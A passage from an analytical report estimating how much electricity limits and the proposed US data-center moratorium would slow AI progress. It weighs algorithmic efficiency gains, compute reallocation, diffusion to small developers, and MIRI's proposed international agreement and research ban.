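The estimate near zero might not be bad news for AI progress under a power limit. If training runs stop growing too, a near-frontier experiment stops needing more compute, and a developer with a fixed amount of research compute can run as many as before. It would run fewer only if it kept enlarging its training runs at the expense of research. So neither version clearly implies that algorithmic progress would slow in proportion to compute. That would require research to need ever more raw compute and labor to be a poor replacement for it.

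The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final runs suggests a very different ratio, though the two sources may define training differently. The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to method, and falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

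### AI systems that need fewer experiments

AI models now do some of this thinking. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they choose experiments on eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or improving a small language model. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

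Each model's multiplier measures how much less compute it needed to match the expert's final score. A model that reaches that score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute as the best experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

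If the same trend held for research at the largest developers, choosing experiments better would more than make up for a freeze on experimental compute, which has been doubling roughly every seven months. But AI models would become better researchers with or without a power limit, so the limit would not be the cause of most of this gain.

A shortage of experiments would induce a gain only if it led developers to use AI differently. In a test that resembles this, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it began to predict results and set conditions for stopping a failing run. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%, mostly because of the extra thinking, which also uses chips and power. The extra thinking would be more worthwhile for experiments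 that occupy thousands of chips, because a similar amount of it could save far more computing.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to frontier research. The problems needed only one chip and could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Models now reach the experts' scores much faster than before, but their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

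The models also rarely went beyond known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. It classified many as adjustments or combinations of published techniques, but found none with a fundamentally new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may not be enough to invent one. Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it asked AI agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Some agents did far better than others, but the agents' best techniques all resembled existing ones.

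Direct tests of invention support the same conclusion. In one set of 140 tasks, an AI agent must improve one component of a machine learning system and show that the improvement also works in other settings and at other scales. Agents are still far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and tuning is easier for them than inventing a new method.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a few new designs produced most past gains, AI has so far been best at finding the less valuable improvements. That could change quickly if models learn to invent methods as fast as they have learned to choose experiments on Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, where the best multiplier doubles every three months. Better data may also matter more than new designs, and much of the work of improving data is repeated adjustment, which AI already does well.

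*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed human staff. AI would have to take over research tasks fast enough that people did not hold it back, and become efficient enough for the same chips to do more and more research. The second condition is harder to meet. Each time the total research done so far doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain acceleration.

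Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest, so the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate span a factor of ten. The calculation is also optimistic for a case where power is limited, because it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and training runs.

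## How large the slowdown would be

A power limit that leaves developers with less electricity than they had planned for delays AI by a fixed amount of time, but one that stops their supply from growing causes a delay that gets longer every year.

Both estimates assume that, without a limit, the power for frontier training grows 2.2× a year, training compute 4.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5× a year. The power and compute rates come from Epoch AI (4.5× is the middle of its range), and the algorithmic rate is the usual one from Ho and colleagues. Delays and percentages without a named source are calculated from these rates, not taken from published forecasts.

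### A one-time shortfall

Suppose developers get 30% less power than they planned, after which their supply grows at its usual rate again. They have 70% of the planned power, so it has to grow 1.43-fold (1 ÷ 0.7) to reach the planned level. The time this takes is

delay = log(1.43) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Power grows 2.2× a year, so a 30% shortfall delays it by 0.45 years, or 5.4 months. With the same chips, 30% less power also means 30% less effective compute. But effective compute grows 13.5× a year, so it recovers from a 30% shortfall in 0.14 years, or 1.6 months.

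The slowdown is therefore much smaller than the shortfall suggests, because improvements in chips and algorithms make effective compute grow faster than power. Those improvements were coming anyway, and nobody has invented anything in response to the shortfall, so the offset is zero. Someone who expected AI to fall 5.4 months behind could easily mistake the shorter delay for an effect of scarcity.

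The delay is longer if researchers also need the missing compute for experiments. In the proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms eventually fall 2.8 months behind schedule (log 1.43 ÷ log 4.5), the same delay as for compute.

One-time improvements can make up much of a one-time shortfall. An induced efficiency gain of 16%, the largest effect of energy prices in the appliance study, would offset 42% of the shortfall and cut the delay from 1.6 months to about one month. Nvidia's tests of power sharing suggest that some operators could fit 35% more racks on the same supply. If they did so only because of the shortfall, the extra racks would offset 84% of it.

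Local bans have caused much less than a 30% shortfall so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans are delaying 2.3 GW of capacity, or 6% of the 38 GW due to come online in 2027. Even if AI developers lost 6% of all their power, effective compute would be only about nine days behind. The 2.3 GW figure dates from October 2026, before voters approved dozens more restrictions.

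### A freeze on power

The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark assumes a far more severe limit in its forecast on Huxiu. It starts with the roughly 60 GW that US data centers of all kinds use now, adds the 57 to 90 GW under construction, and assumes that another 230 to 340 GW of planned projects would be frozen. It doesn't consider whether developers would build abroad instead.

GeekPark acknowledges that many of the planned projects are speculative. In Texas, large customers have requested 474 GW of grid connections, about five times the grid's peak demand. But a partial freeze is plausible, since about 41% of planned US capacity is in states whose new governors have promised some kind of pause.

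Users would notice little for a year or two, because the sites for the current generation of models are already built or nearly finished. The freeze would affect the models planned for 2028 to 2030. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 GW by then, while the largest site today has just over 1 GW.

GeekPark forecasts that effective compute will grow sixfold a year, compared with 12 to 15 times a year before. The forecast combines a tripling from algorithms with a doubling that GeekPark attributes to more efficient chips. It calculates the doubling by dividing the growth of training compute by the growth of power. GeekPark describes the result as a fall to 40 to 50% of the old rate.

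That comparison makes the slowdown look larger than it is, because growth compounds. Sixfold growth is 2.58 doublings a year and 13.5-fold growth is 3.75, so developers would keep 69% of their former pace. Progress that used to take 12 months would take about 17. GeekPark also calculates growth using Epoch AI's faster estimate of algorithmic progress, 10× a year. Growth then falls from 40–50× to about 20×, which is 79% of the former pace in doublings.

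However, GeekPark's factor of 2 is too high for a long freeze. Chips have become only about 1.4× as efficient each year, and most of the rest of that factor came from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer for many more years. With efficiency gains from chips alone, effective compute would grow 4.2× a year (1.4 × 3), or 55% of the former pace. Growth could be even slower in the first year, because operators replace chips gradually. If average performance per watt rose by only 3%, effective compute would grow 3.1×, or 43% of the former pace.

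These figures also assume that algorithms keep improving 3× a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, the result depends only on how fast compute grows:

share of former pace = log(compute growth under the freeze) ÷ log(4.5)

This gives 46% if compute still grows 2× a year and 22% if it grows 1.4×. Faster algorithmic progress beforehand wouldn't help, because it would slow by the same proportion. But algorithmic progress would take time to fall to the slower rate, so the early part of a freeze would be closer to the 69% and 55% cases.

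The number of researchers also makes a large difference. When the model includes labor and staff grows 1.6× a year, the shares rise from 46% and 22% to 53% and 33%. If AI made the effective research workforce grow 10× a year, the shares would be 69% and 55%, the same as if the freeze had not slowed algorithms at all. But that much AI labor would be hard to sustain, because it also needs chips and power.

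### What it would take to make up the loss

Algorithms would fully offset a freeze only if they improved fast enough to return effective compute growth to 13.5× a year. That would take a 6.8× improvement each year if compute grows 2× a year (13.5 ÷ 2), or 9.6× if compute grows 1.4× (13.5 ÷ 1.4).

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms already improve 10× a year. Without a freeze, developers would have that progress and more power as well, so to keep up during a freeze they would need algorithms to improve 23× to 32× a year. Whatever the background rate, the freeze would have to make each year's improvement 2.3 to 3.2 times as large to offset the slowdown fully.

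A smaller response would still help. If algorithmic progress rose from 3× to 4× a year, the offset would be

log(4 ÷ 3) ÷ log(13.5 ÷ 6) = 35%

when compute grows 2× a year, and 25% when it grows 1.4×.

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Share of former pace | Behind after three years | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 100% | – | – |
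| One-time shortfall of 30% | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | 100% | 1.6 months | 0 |
| Freeze, GeekPark's rates | 2× | 3× | 6× | 69% | 11 months | 0 |
| Freeze, chip gains only | 1.4× | 3× | 4.2× | 55% | 16 months | 0 |
| Freeze, algorithms slow too | 2× | 1.7× | 3.3× | 46% | 19 months | −73% |
| Freeze, chip gains only, algorithms slow too | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.8× | 22% | 28 months | −73% |
| Freeze, algorithms speed up | 2× | 4× | 8× | 80% | 7 months | 35% |
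| Freeze, chip gains only, algorithms speed up | 1.4× | 4× | 5.6× | 66% | 12 months | 25% |

GeekPark published only the three growth rates in its row. The negative offsets are closer to zero than the −95% in the earlier proportional-model example because algorithms contribute less of the growth here.

The three views differ by a factor of two to three in how far behind AI would be after three years. Going from 3× to 4× is an extra gain of a third every year, whereas the 16% gain in central air conditioners took fifteen years. AI research moves much faster than appliance design, and the incentive under a binding limit would be stronger, but nobody has measured an induced gain of a third a year in any field covered here.

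If growth in AI models' time horizons slowed in proportion to growth in effective compute, their doubling time would lengthen from about 3.6 months now to 5.2 months at GeekPark's rates and 16 months in the slowest case.

### Moving power from users to research

The table assumes that developers keep the same split of power between research and users, but they could protect research by serving fewer people. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% went to research and development.

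If a developer split its power evenly between research and inference, moving half of its inference power to research would give it 1.5 times as much power for research, the same increase as about six months of normal power growth. Moving all of it would double the power for research, which is equivalent to ten and a half months of growth, but the developer would have to stop serving users and would lose the revenue that pays for the research. In both cases the gain would be temporary relief that the developer couldn't repeat with the same power.

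Demand from users may instead take power away from research. GeekPark cites a Deloitte forecast that inference will account for about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023. It also cites Gartner's estimate that an AI agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chat.

Whether a fixed amount of power could serve these users depends on how quickly use grows. Goldman Sachs, which GeekPark also cites, forecasts a 24-fold increase in tokens from 2026 to 2030, or about 2.2× a year. The capacity to run agents on each unit of computing has recently grown about 1.8× a year, and computing per watt has grown 1.4× a year. Together, these gains increase the capacity to run agents per watt by about 2.5× a year, slightly more than the forecast growth in use.

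On those figures, developers could serve all their users without taking power from research. But this requires operators to keep installing new chips at the current rate, which is difficult under a freeze. The token forecast may also be too low. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

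Developers can also shift power from experiments to final training runs. Final runs take up only a small share of research computing, about 10% at OpenAI in 2024. If a developer kept increasing the power for its final runs 2.2× a year under a freeze, those runs would take up 48% after two years, and experiments would have 43% less power. The loss in useful work would be a little smaller, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Epoch AI lists failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs as reasons.

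Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply that a roughly even split between training and experiments would be best for long-run progress. If so, developers could gain a lot by moving power into final training runs. But they spend far more on experiments, which suggests that they consider experiments more valuable than these figures imply. If they are right, protecting the next model would slow later progress more.

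### Taking a larger share of a fixed total

A freeze on all data centers wouldn't immediately freeze the leading AI developers, because they use less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The equivalent of around 16 million was probably in operation worldwide, so the five developers' share was about 38%. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models, image and video generators, recommendation systems and much else.

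OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. If they started with 20% of a fixed supply of power and their power capacity kept growing 2.2× a year, they would reach 80% in about 21 months. If their capacity tripled each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, they would get there in 15 months. If all five developers grew 2.2× a year, their combined share would rise from 38% to 80% in about 11 months.

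The top developers may have less room to increase their share of computing by the time a freeze takes effect. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles from 20% to 40% in two and a half years, or by mid-2028, about when GeekPark expects US capacity to stop growing. They could then keep increasing their power at the old rate of 2.2× a year for only ten and a half months before reaching 80%. These are shares of world computing, and the timing could differ within the United States.

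Taking over other companies' computing is also expensive, and much of it is already committed under long contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, more than Anthropic had spent on all its computing the year before. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though total supply was growing quickly. If supply stopped growing, developers would probably have to pay much more.

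So a freeze could leave the most capable models on schedule for a year or two while smaller developers and other users of AI lose computing. The leading developers would then slow down too. This delay isn't an efficiency gain, since total computing per watt stays the same.

Even without a freeze, the leaders can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. Once they use most of its computing, continuing to grow 4× a year would require annual investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If their compute would have grown only 3× a year without a freeze, their effective compute would have grown 9× a year. A freeze that reduced that to 4.2× would preserve 65% of the former pace, rather than 55%. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect slower growth without a freeze, which would make the loss from a freeze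 smaller.

### Longer training runs

A developer short of power can also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027.

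The limit comes from the cost of starting early. For a given release date, a longer run has more time to compute but has to use older algorithms and chips. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L has effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's rates are 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× a year for computing per dollar, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

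An 8.6-month training run does 2.6 times as much computing as a 100-day run that ends on the same date. Because it starts earlier, it uses older methods and chips, which reduces its advantage in effective compute to 41%. That would almost exactly make up for a 30% shortfall in power. But developers were already lengthening their runs, so most of this gain would come anyway, and the shortfall could at most make it come sooner.

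The best length for a training run also depends on how fast the field is progressing. If a freeze slowed algorithmic progress to 1.3× a year, as in the slowest case in the table, a developer would lose less by starting early. The best length would then rise to about 22 months. Longer runs would reduce the slowdown somewhat, but users would wait much longer for each new model.

When training runs stop getting longer, compute growth will slow unless developers add chips faster, which takes more power. If they don't, effective compute would grow about 9.2× a year (2.2 × 1.4 × 3) even with no limit on power. A freeze that left growth at 4.2× a year would again preserve about 65% of that slower pace.

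### More computing from the same electricity

Greater efficiency often increases the use of a resource. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient coal engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call this added use the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption.

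Efficiency gains in computing don't always lead to much higher energy use. Data centers' electricity use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, according to Wiesner and colleagues, while the computing they did grew by 550%. Demand eventually leveled off because people can watch only so much video. Reasoning models have no such obvious limit, because more computing keeps producing better answers. Wiesner and colleagues expect developers to put even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency toward deeper reasoning and wider use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the use of AI is growing faster than the cost of computing is falling, so total spending keeps rising.

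Under a fixed ceiling on power, the rebound can't raise electricity use, so it only increases computing. Suppose engineers halve the electricity needed for each token, and every 1% fall in the price of tokens raises their use by about 1.5%. Without a ceiling, and with prices falling by half, customers would use 2.8 times as many tokens and electricity use would rise by 41%. With a ceiling, the operator can produce only twice as many tokens, and can sell them all by cutting the price 37%. The operator keeps the rest of the saving as profit, which gives it more reason to look for further savings.

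If demand responded much less to price, so that halving the price raised use only 1.4-fold, the operator would need about 30% less electricity than before and the ceiling would no longer limit it. The estimates in the table therefore depend on demand being strong enough for developers to turn every saving into more computing.

Wiesner and colleagues recommend caps on resource use, along with taxes, to control the rebound. A cap reliably limits electricity use and the resulting emissions, but it doesn't limit the amount of computing or ensure that the extra computing goes to research. If cheaper models attract more users, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did, a developer under a power limit could make its models much more efficient to run and still have no more power to train the next one.

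## What this means for slowing AI by limiting electricity

Opponents of limits on data centers can use the argument that efficiency makes up for missing power to claim that a pause would fail, and supporters can use it to claim that a pause would do little harm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead think that limits on computing will fail without limits on research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of AI far smarter than humans.

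In public, both sides of the American debate mostly assume that efficiency gains would offset little of the slowdown. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office calls his proposed moratorium a "reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Koopman and Frazier (2026) oppose it in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, arguing that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI."

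An opponent of a pause can't consistently claim both that it would leave frontier AI on schedule and that it would cost the United States its lead. But a pause could keep frontier AI on schedule for a year or two and still hurt ordinary users, because the leading developers could take computing away from them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

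### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States, including projects already under way. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers, electricity bills and the environment, and had explicitly ended the moratorium. Existing data centers could keep running, with no cap on their electricity use.

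This is stricter than GeekPark's scenario, in which developers finish the projects they have started and US capacity roughly doubles. The bill doesn't define "upgrading". If the term covers replacing old chips with better ones, computing capacity would hardly grow. With algorithms still improving 3× a year, developers would then progress at about 42% of their former pace, compared with 55% if they could keep installing better chips.

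A ban on upgrades would also change which efficiency gains are worth pursuing. Operators couldn't use saved power to run more servers, so cutting electricity use by 10% at the 100 MW example site would save only $7 million a year on the electricity bill, compared with the $44 million it was worth under a power limit. Doing the same work with 10% fewer operations would still be worth $111 million. The ban would give operators little new reason to improve cooling, and most of the induced gains would have to come from algorithms.

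The bill is unlikely to become law soon. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists only one action on the Senate version, a referral to committee in March. In June Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a national pause, but few colleagues joined him, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not endorse it (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

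Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Two weeks later, a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill's passage, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Pallone may become the committee's next chair and had threatened a moratorium if Democrats won the House. The current chair, Brett Guthrie, remains firmly opposed, according to *Daily on Energy* (Patteson and Merino, 2026). Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to start again. President Trump, whose administration promotes data centers, could also veto the bill.

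### How much a pause on building would slow AI

Some people who fear superintelligent AI argue that if every country stopped building data centers, the race to develop it would lose most of its speed. If growth in computing accounts for half of all progress, and half of the progress in algorithms also depends on that growth, stopping it would leave AI advancing at a quarter of its old pace, close to the slowest case in the previous section (22%). They also expect a moratorium to signal to other governments and researchers that advanced AI is too dangerous to build. A pause does less the later it comes, because all the chips already installed keep running.

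Others who want AI slowed reply that better algorithms would eventually let a single machine do what now takes a data center. How soon that happens depends on how fast algorithms improve without more computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do 10²⁴ operations in two years, about a hundredth of the computing in a recent frontier training run. Algorithms would have to become 100 times as efficient to make up the difference. That would take about four years if efficiency grew 3× a year, but about 18 years if it grew 1.3× a year. It could take longer if many of the gains are scale-dependent.

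Another criticism is that a pause is a poor safety strategy because even a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Developers could meanwhile move chips from serving users to research, hire more researchers, and help build power plants for when construction resumes.

The rates in the previous section support that estimate. If algorithms keep improving 3× a year, a one-year freeze puts developers five to seven months behind. A developer that splits its computing evenly between research and users could recover about two of those months by moving half of its users' share to research. But the bill has no end date, so the delay would grow by another five to seven months each year. Critics also fear that tying AI safety to a partisan fight over electricity and water would make broader regulation harder to pass.

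Development could also move abroad. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia. However, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, and few if any countries have them. The ban's effectiveness would depend on whether officials could enforce it on chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

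The export ban wouldn't stop China from building data centers with its own chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. After that, progress at the frontier would depend on Chinese developers. They would have less computing power than American developers have now and no stronger American models to learn from, so the frontier would probably still advance more slowly than without the pause.

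### Whether efficiency helps small developers catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and smaller ones reach them later, which gives governments and companies time to prepare defenses.

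If a power limit speeds up efficiency gains, small developers might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The table uses an example in which a leading developer has 100 times as much compute as a small one, and a dangerous capability requires 100 times the leader's current effective compute. The small developer never buys more chips but learns every new algorithm immediately. Under the freeze, the leader's compute grows only as fast as chips improve, 1.4× a year.

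| Case | Leader reaches the capability | Small developer reaches it | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, algorithms improve 3× a year | 1.8 years | 8.4 years | 6.6 years |
| Freeze, algorithms still improve 3× a year | 3.2 years | 8.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Freeze, algorithms speed up to 4× a year | 2.7 years | 6.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Freeze, algorithms slow to 1.3× a year | 7.7 years | 35 years | 27 years |

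The freeze helps a small developer reach a given capability sooner only if it makes algorithms improve faster than they otherwise would. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the freeze delays only the leader, so the small developer's lag behind the leader still shrinks. But if a shortage of experiments substantially slows algorithmic progress, the freeze delays small developers by decades.

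New methods also have to reach small developers and work on small machines. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes its methods. A power limit might also steer researchers toward ideas they can test with little computing power, which may be the most useful ones for developers with few chips.

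The MIRI Technical Governance Team's later estimates suggest that existing capabilities spread faster than the table implies. If small developers become 16 to 60 times more efficient each year at reproducing those capabilities, one with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in one to two years. At 3× a year, it would take about four years. Part of the faster rate comes from distilling stronger models.

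Small developers may not need to train a model. Anyone can download the best open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. A moratorium on building in the United States wouldn't stop Chinese developers from releasing more open models, so for now downloads probably spread dangerous capabilities faster than cheaper training does.

### Whether AI would jump ahead when a limit ends

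Developers would keep any better algorithms they found while electricity was limited. If they then got much more computing all at once, AI could improve very quickly. The next table shows what would happen after a three-year freeze if developers' computing immediately rose to the level it would have reached without the freeze.

| Algorithms during the freeze | Position before the limit ends | Position after computing returns |
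|---|---|---|
| Improve 3× a year | 16 months behind | On the old path |
| Speed up to 4× a year | 12 months behind | 4 months ahead |
| Slow to 1.3× a year | 28 months behind | 12 months behind |

In each case, the return of computing power adds about 16 months of progress at once. That leaves companies and regulators little time to test new models, even if AI only returns to the path it was already on. AI ends up further ahead than it would have been without the limit only if the freeze induced efficiency gains. Scale-dependent gains could make the jump somewhat larger, because they become available again when training runs grow.

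The computing also has to return quickly, which is hard after a ban on construction. In this example, developers would need about 33 times as much computing and 11 times as much power. Chip makers have little reason to stockpile chips that nobody can install, and new sites take a year or more to build. The main exception is data centers that the bill would leave half-finished. By GeekPark's count, finishing them would roughly double the country's data center power. That would add only three to four months of progress, plus any gains from newer chips.

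A legal cap on electricity use would carry a greater risk than a grid shortage if it let companies keep building data centers. They could install chips, leave them switched off, and turn them on within days of the cap ending. A grid shortage normally eases more slowly, because utilities connect one site at a time.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with the United States and China and aims to include every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed by their figures. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities, where they could still run existing models. The council in charge could also cap chip production, so that no country could stockpile chips,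 leave the agreement and race ahead.

Scher and colleagues think research limits are necessary because AI improves through both computing and algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, a training run would need 243 times fewer operations after five years to reach the same performance. A single H100 could then train a model in about seven weeks that matches the best one the agreement allows today. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Limits on computing would not necessarily prevent such discoveries, since by Barnett's count researchers could have made half of the past innovations on eight H100s.

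*Article VIII* of an earlier draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict research on more efficient training methods, training on consumer hardware and more efficient AI chips. That is most of the research a power shortage would encourage. *Why a research ban?*, on the same website, acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but predicts that a ban on publishing them would deter perhaps 99.9% of people.

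Some safety researchers object that a research ban would also slow the work of making AI safe, which benefits from experiments on capable models and from AI assistants. They would rather keep developing AI slowly, as long as people can show they control it. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, so the world should be ready to wait for decades. It is also unclear which research a ban should cover. Critics also worry about governments tracking researchers, but Scher and colleagues think letting a handful of people control superintelligent AI is more dangerous.

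Enforcing the agreement has become harder since Scher and colleagues drafted it in 2025. They expected monitoring to be practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. AI models can now do some of it. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the models needed only one H100, far below the agreement's limit for unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if AI can do much of AI research before a halt begins, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

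The case for a research ban also depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on computing. If a tight limit on computing slowed that progress to 1.3× a year, five years of research would cut the operations needed by a factor of only 3.7. Limits on computing alone would then stay effective for much longer, although a sudden breakthrough could still undermine them.
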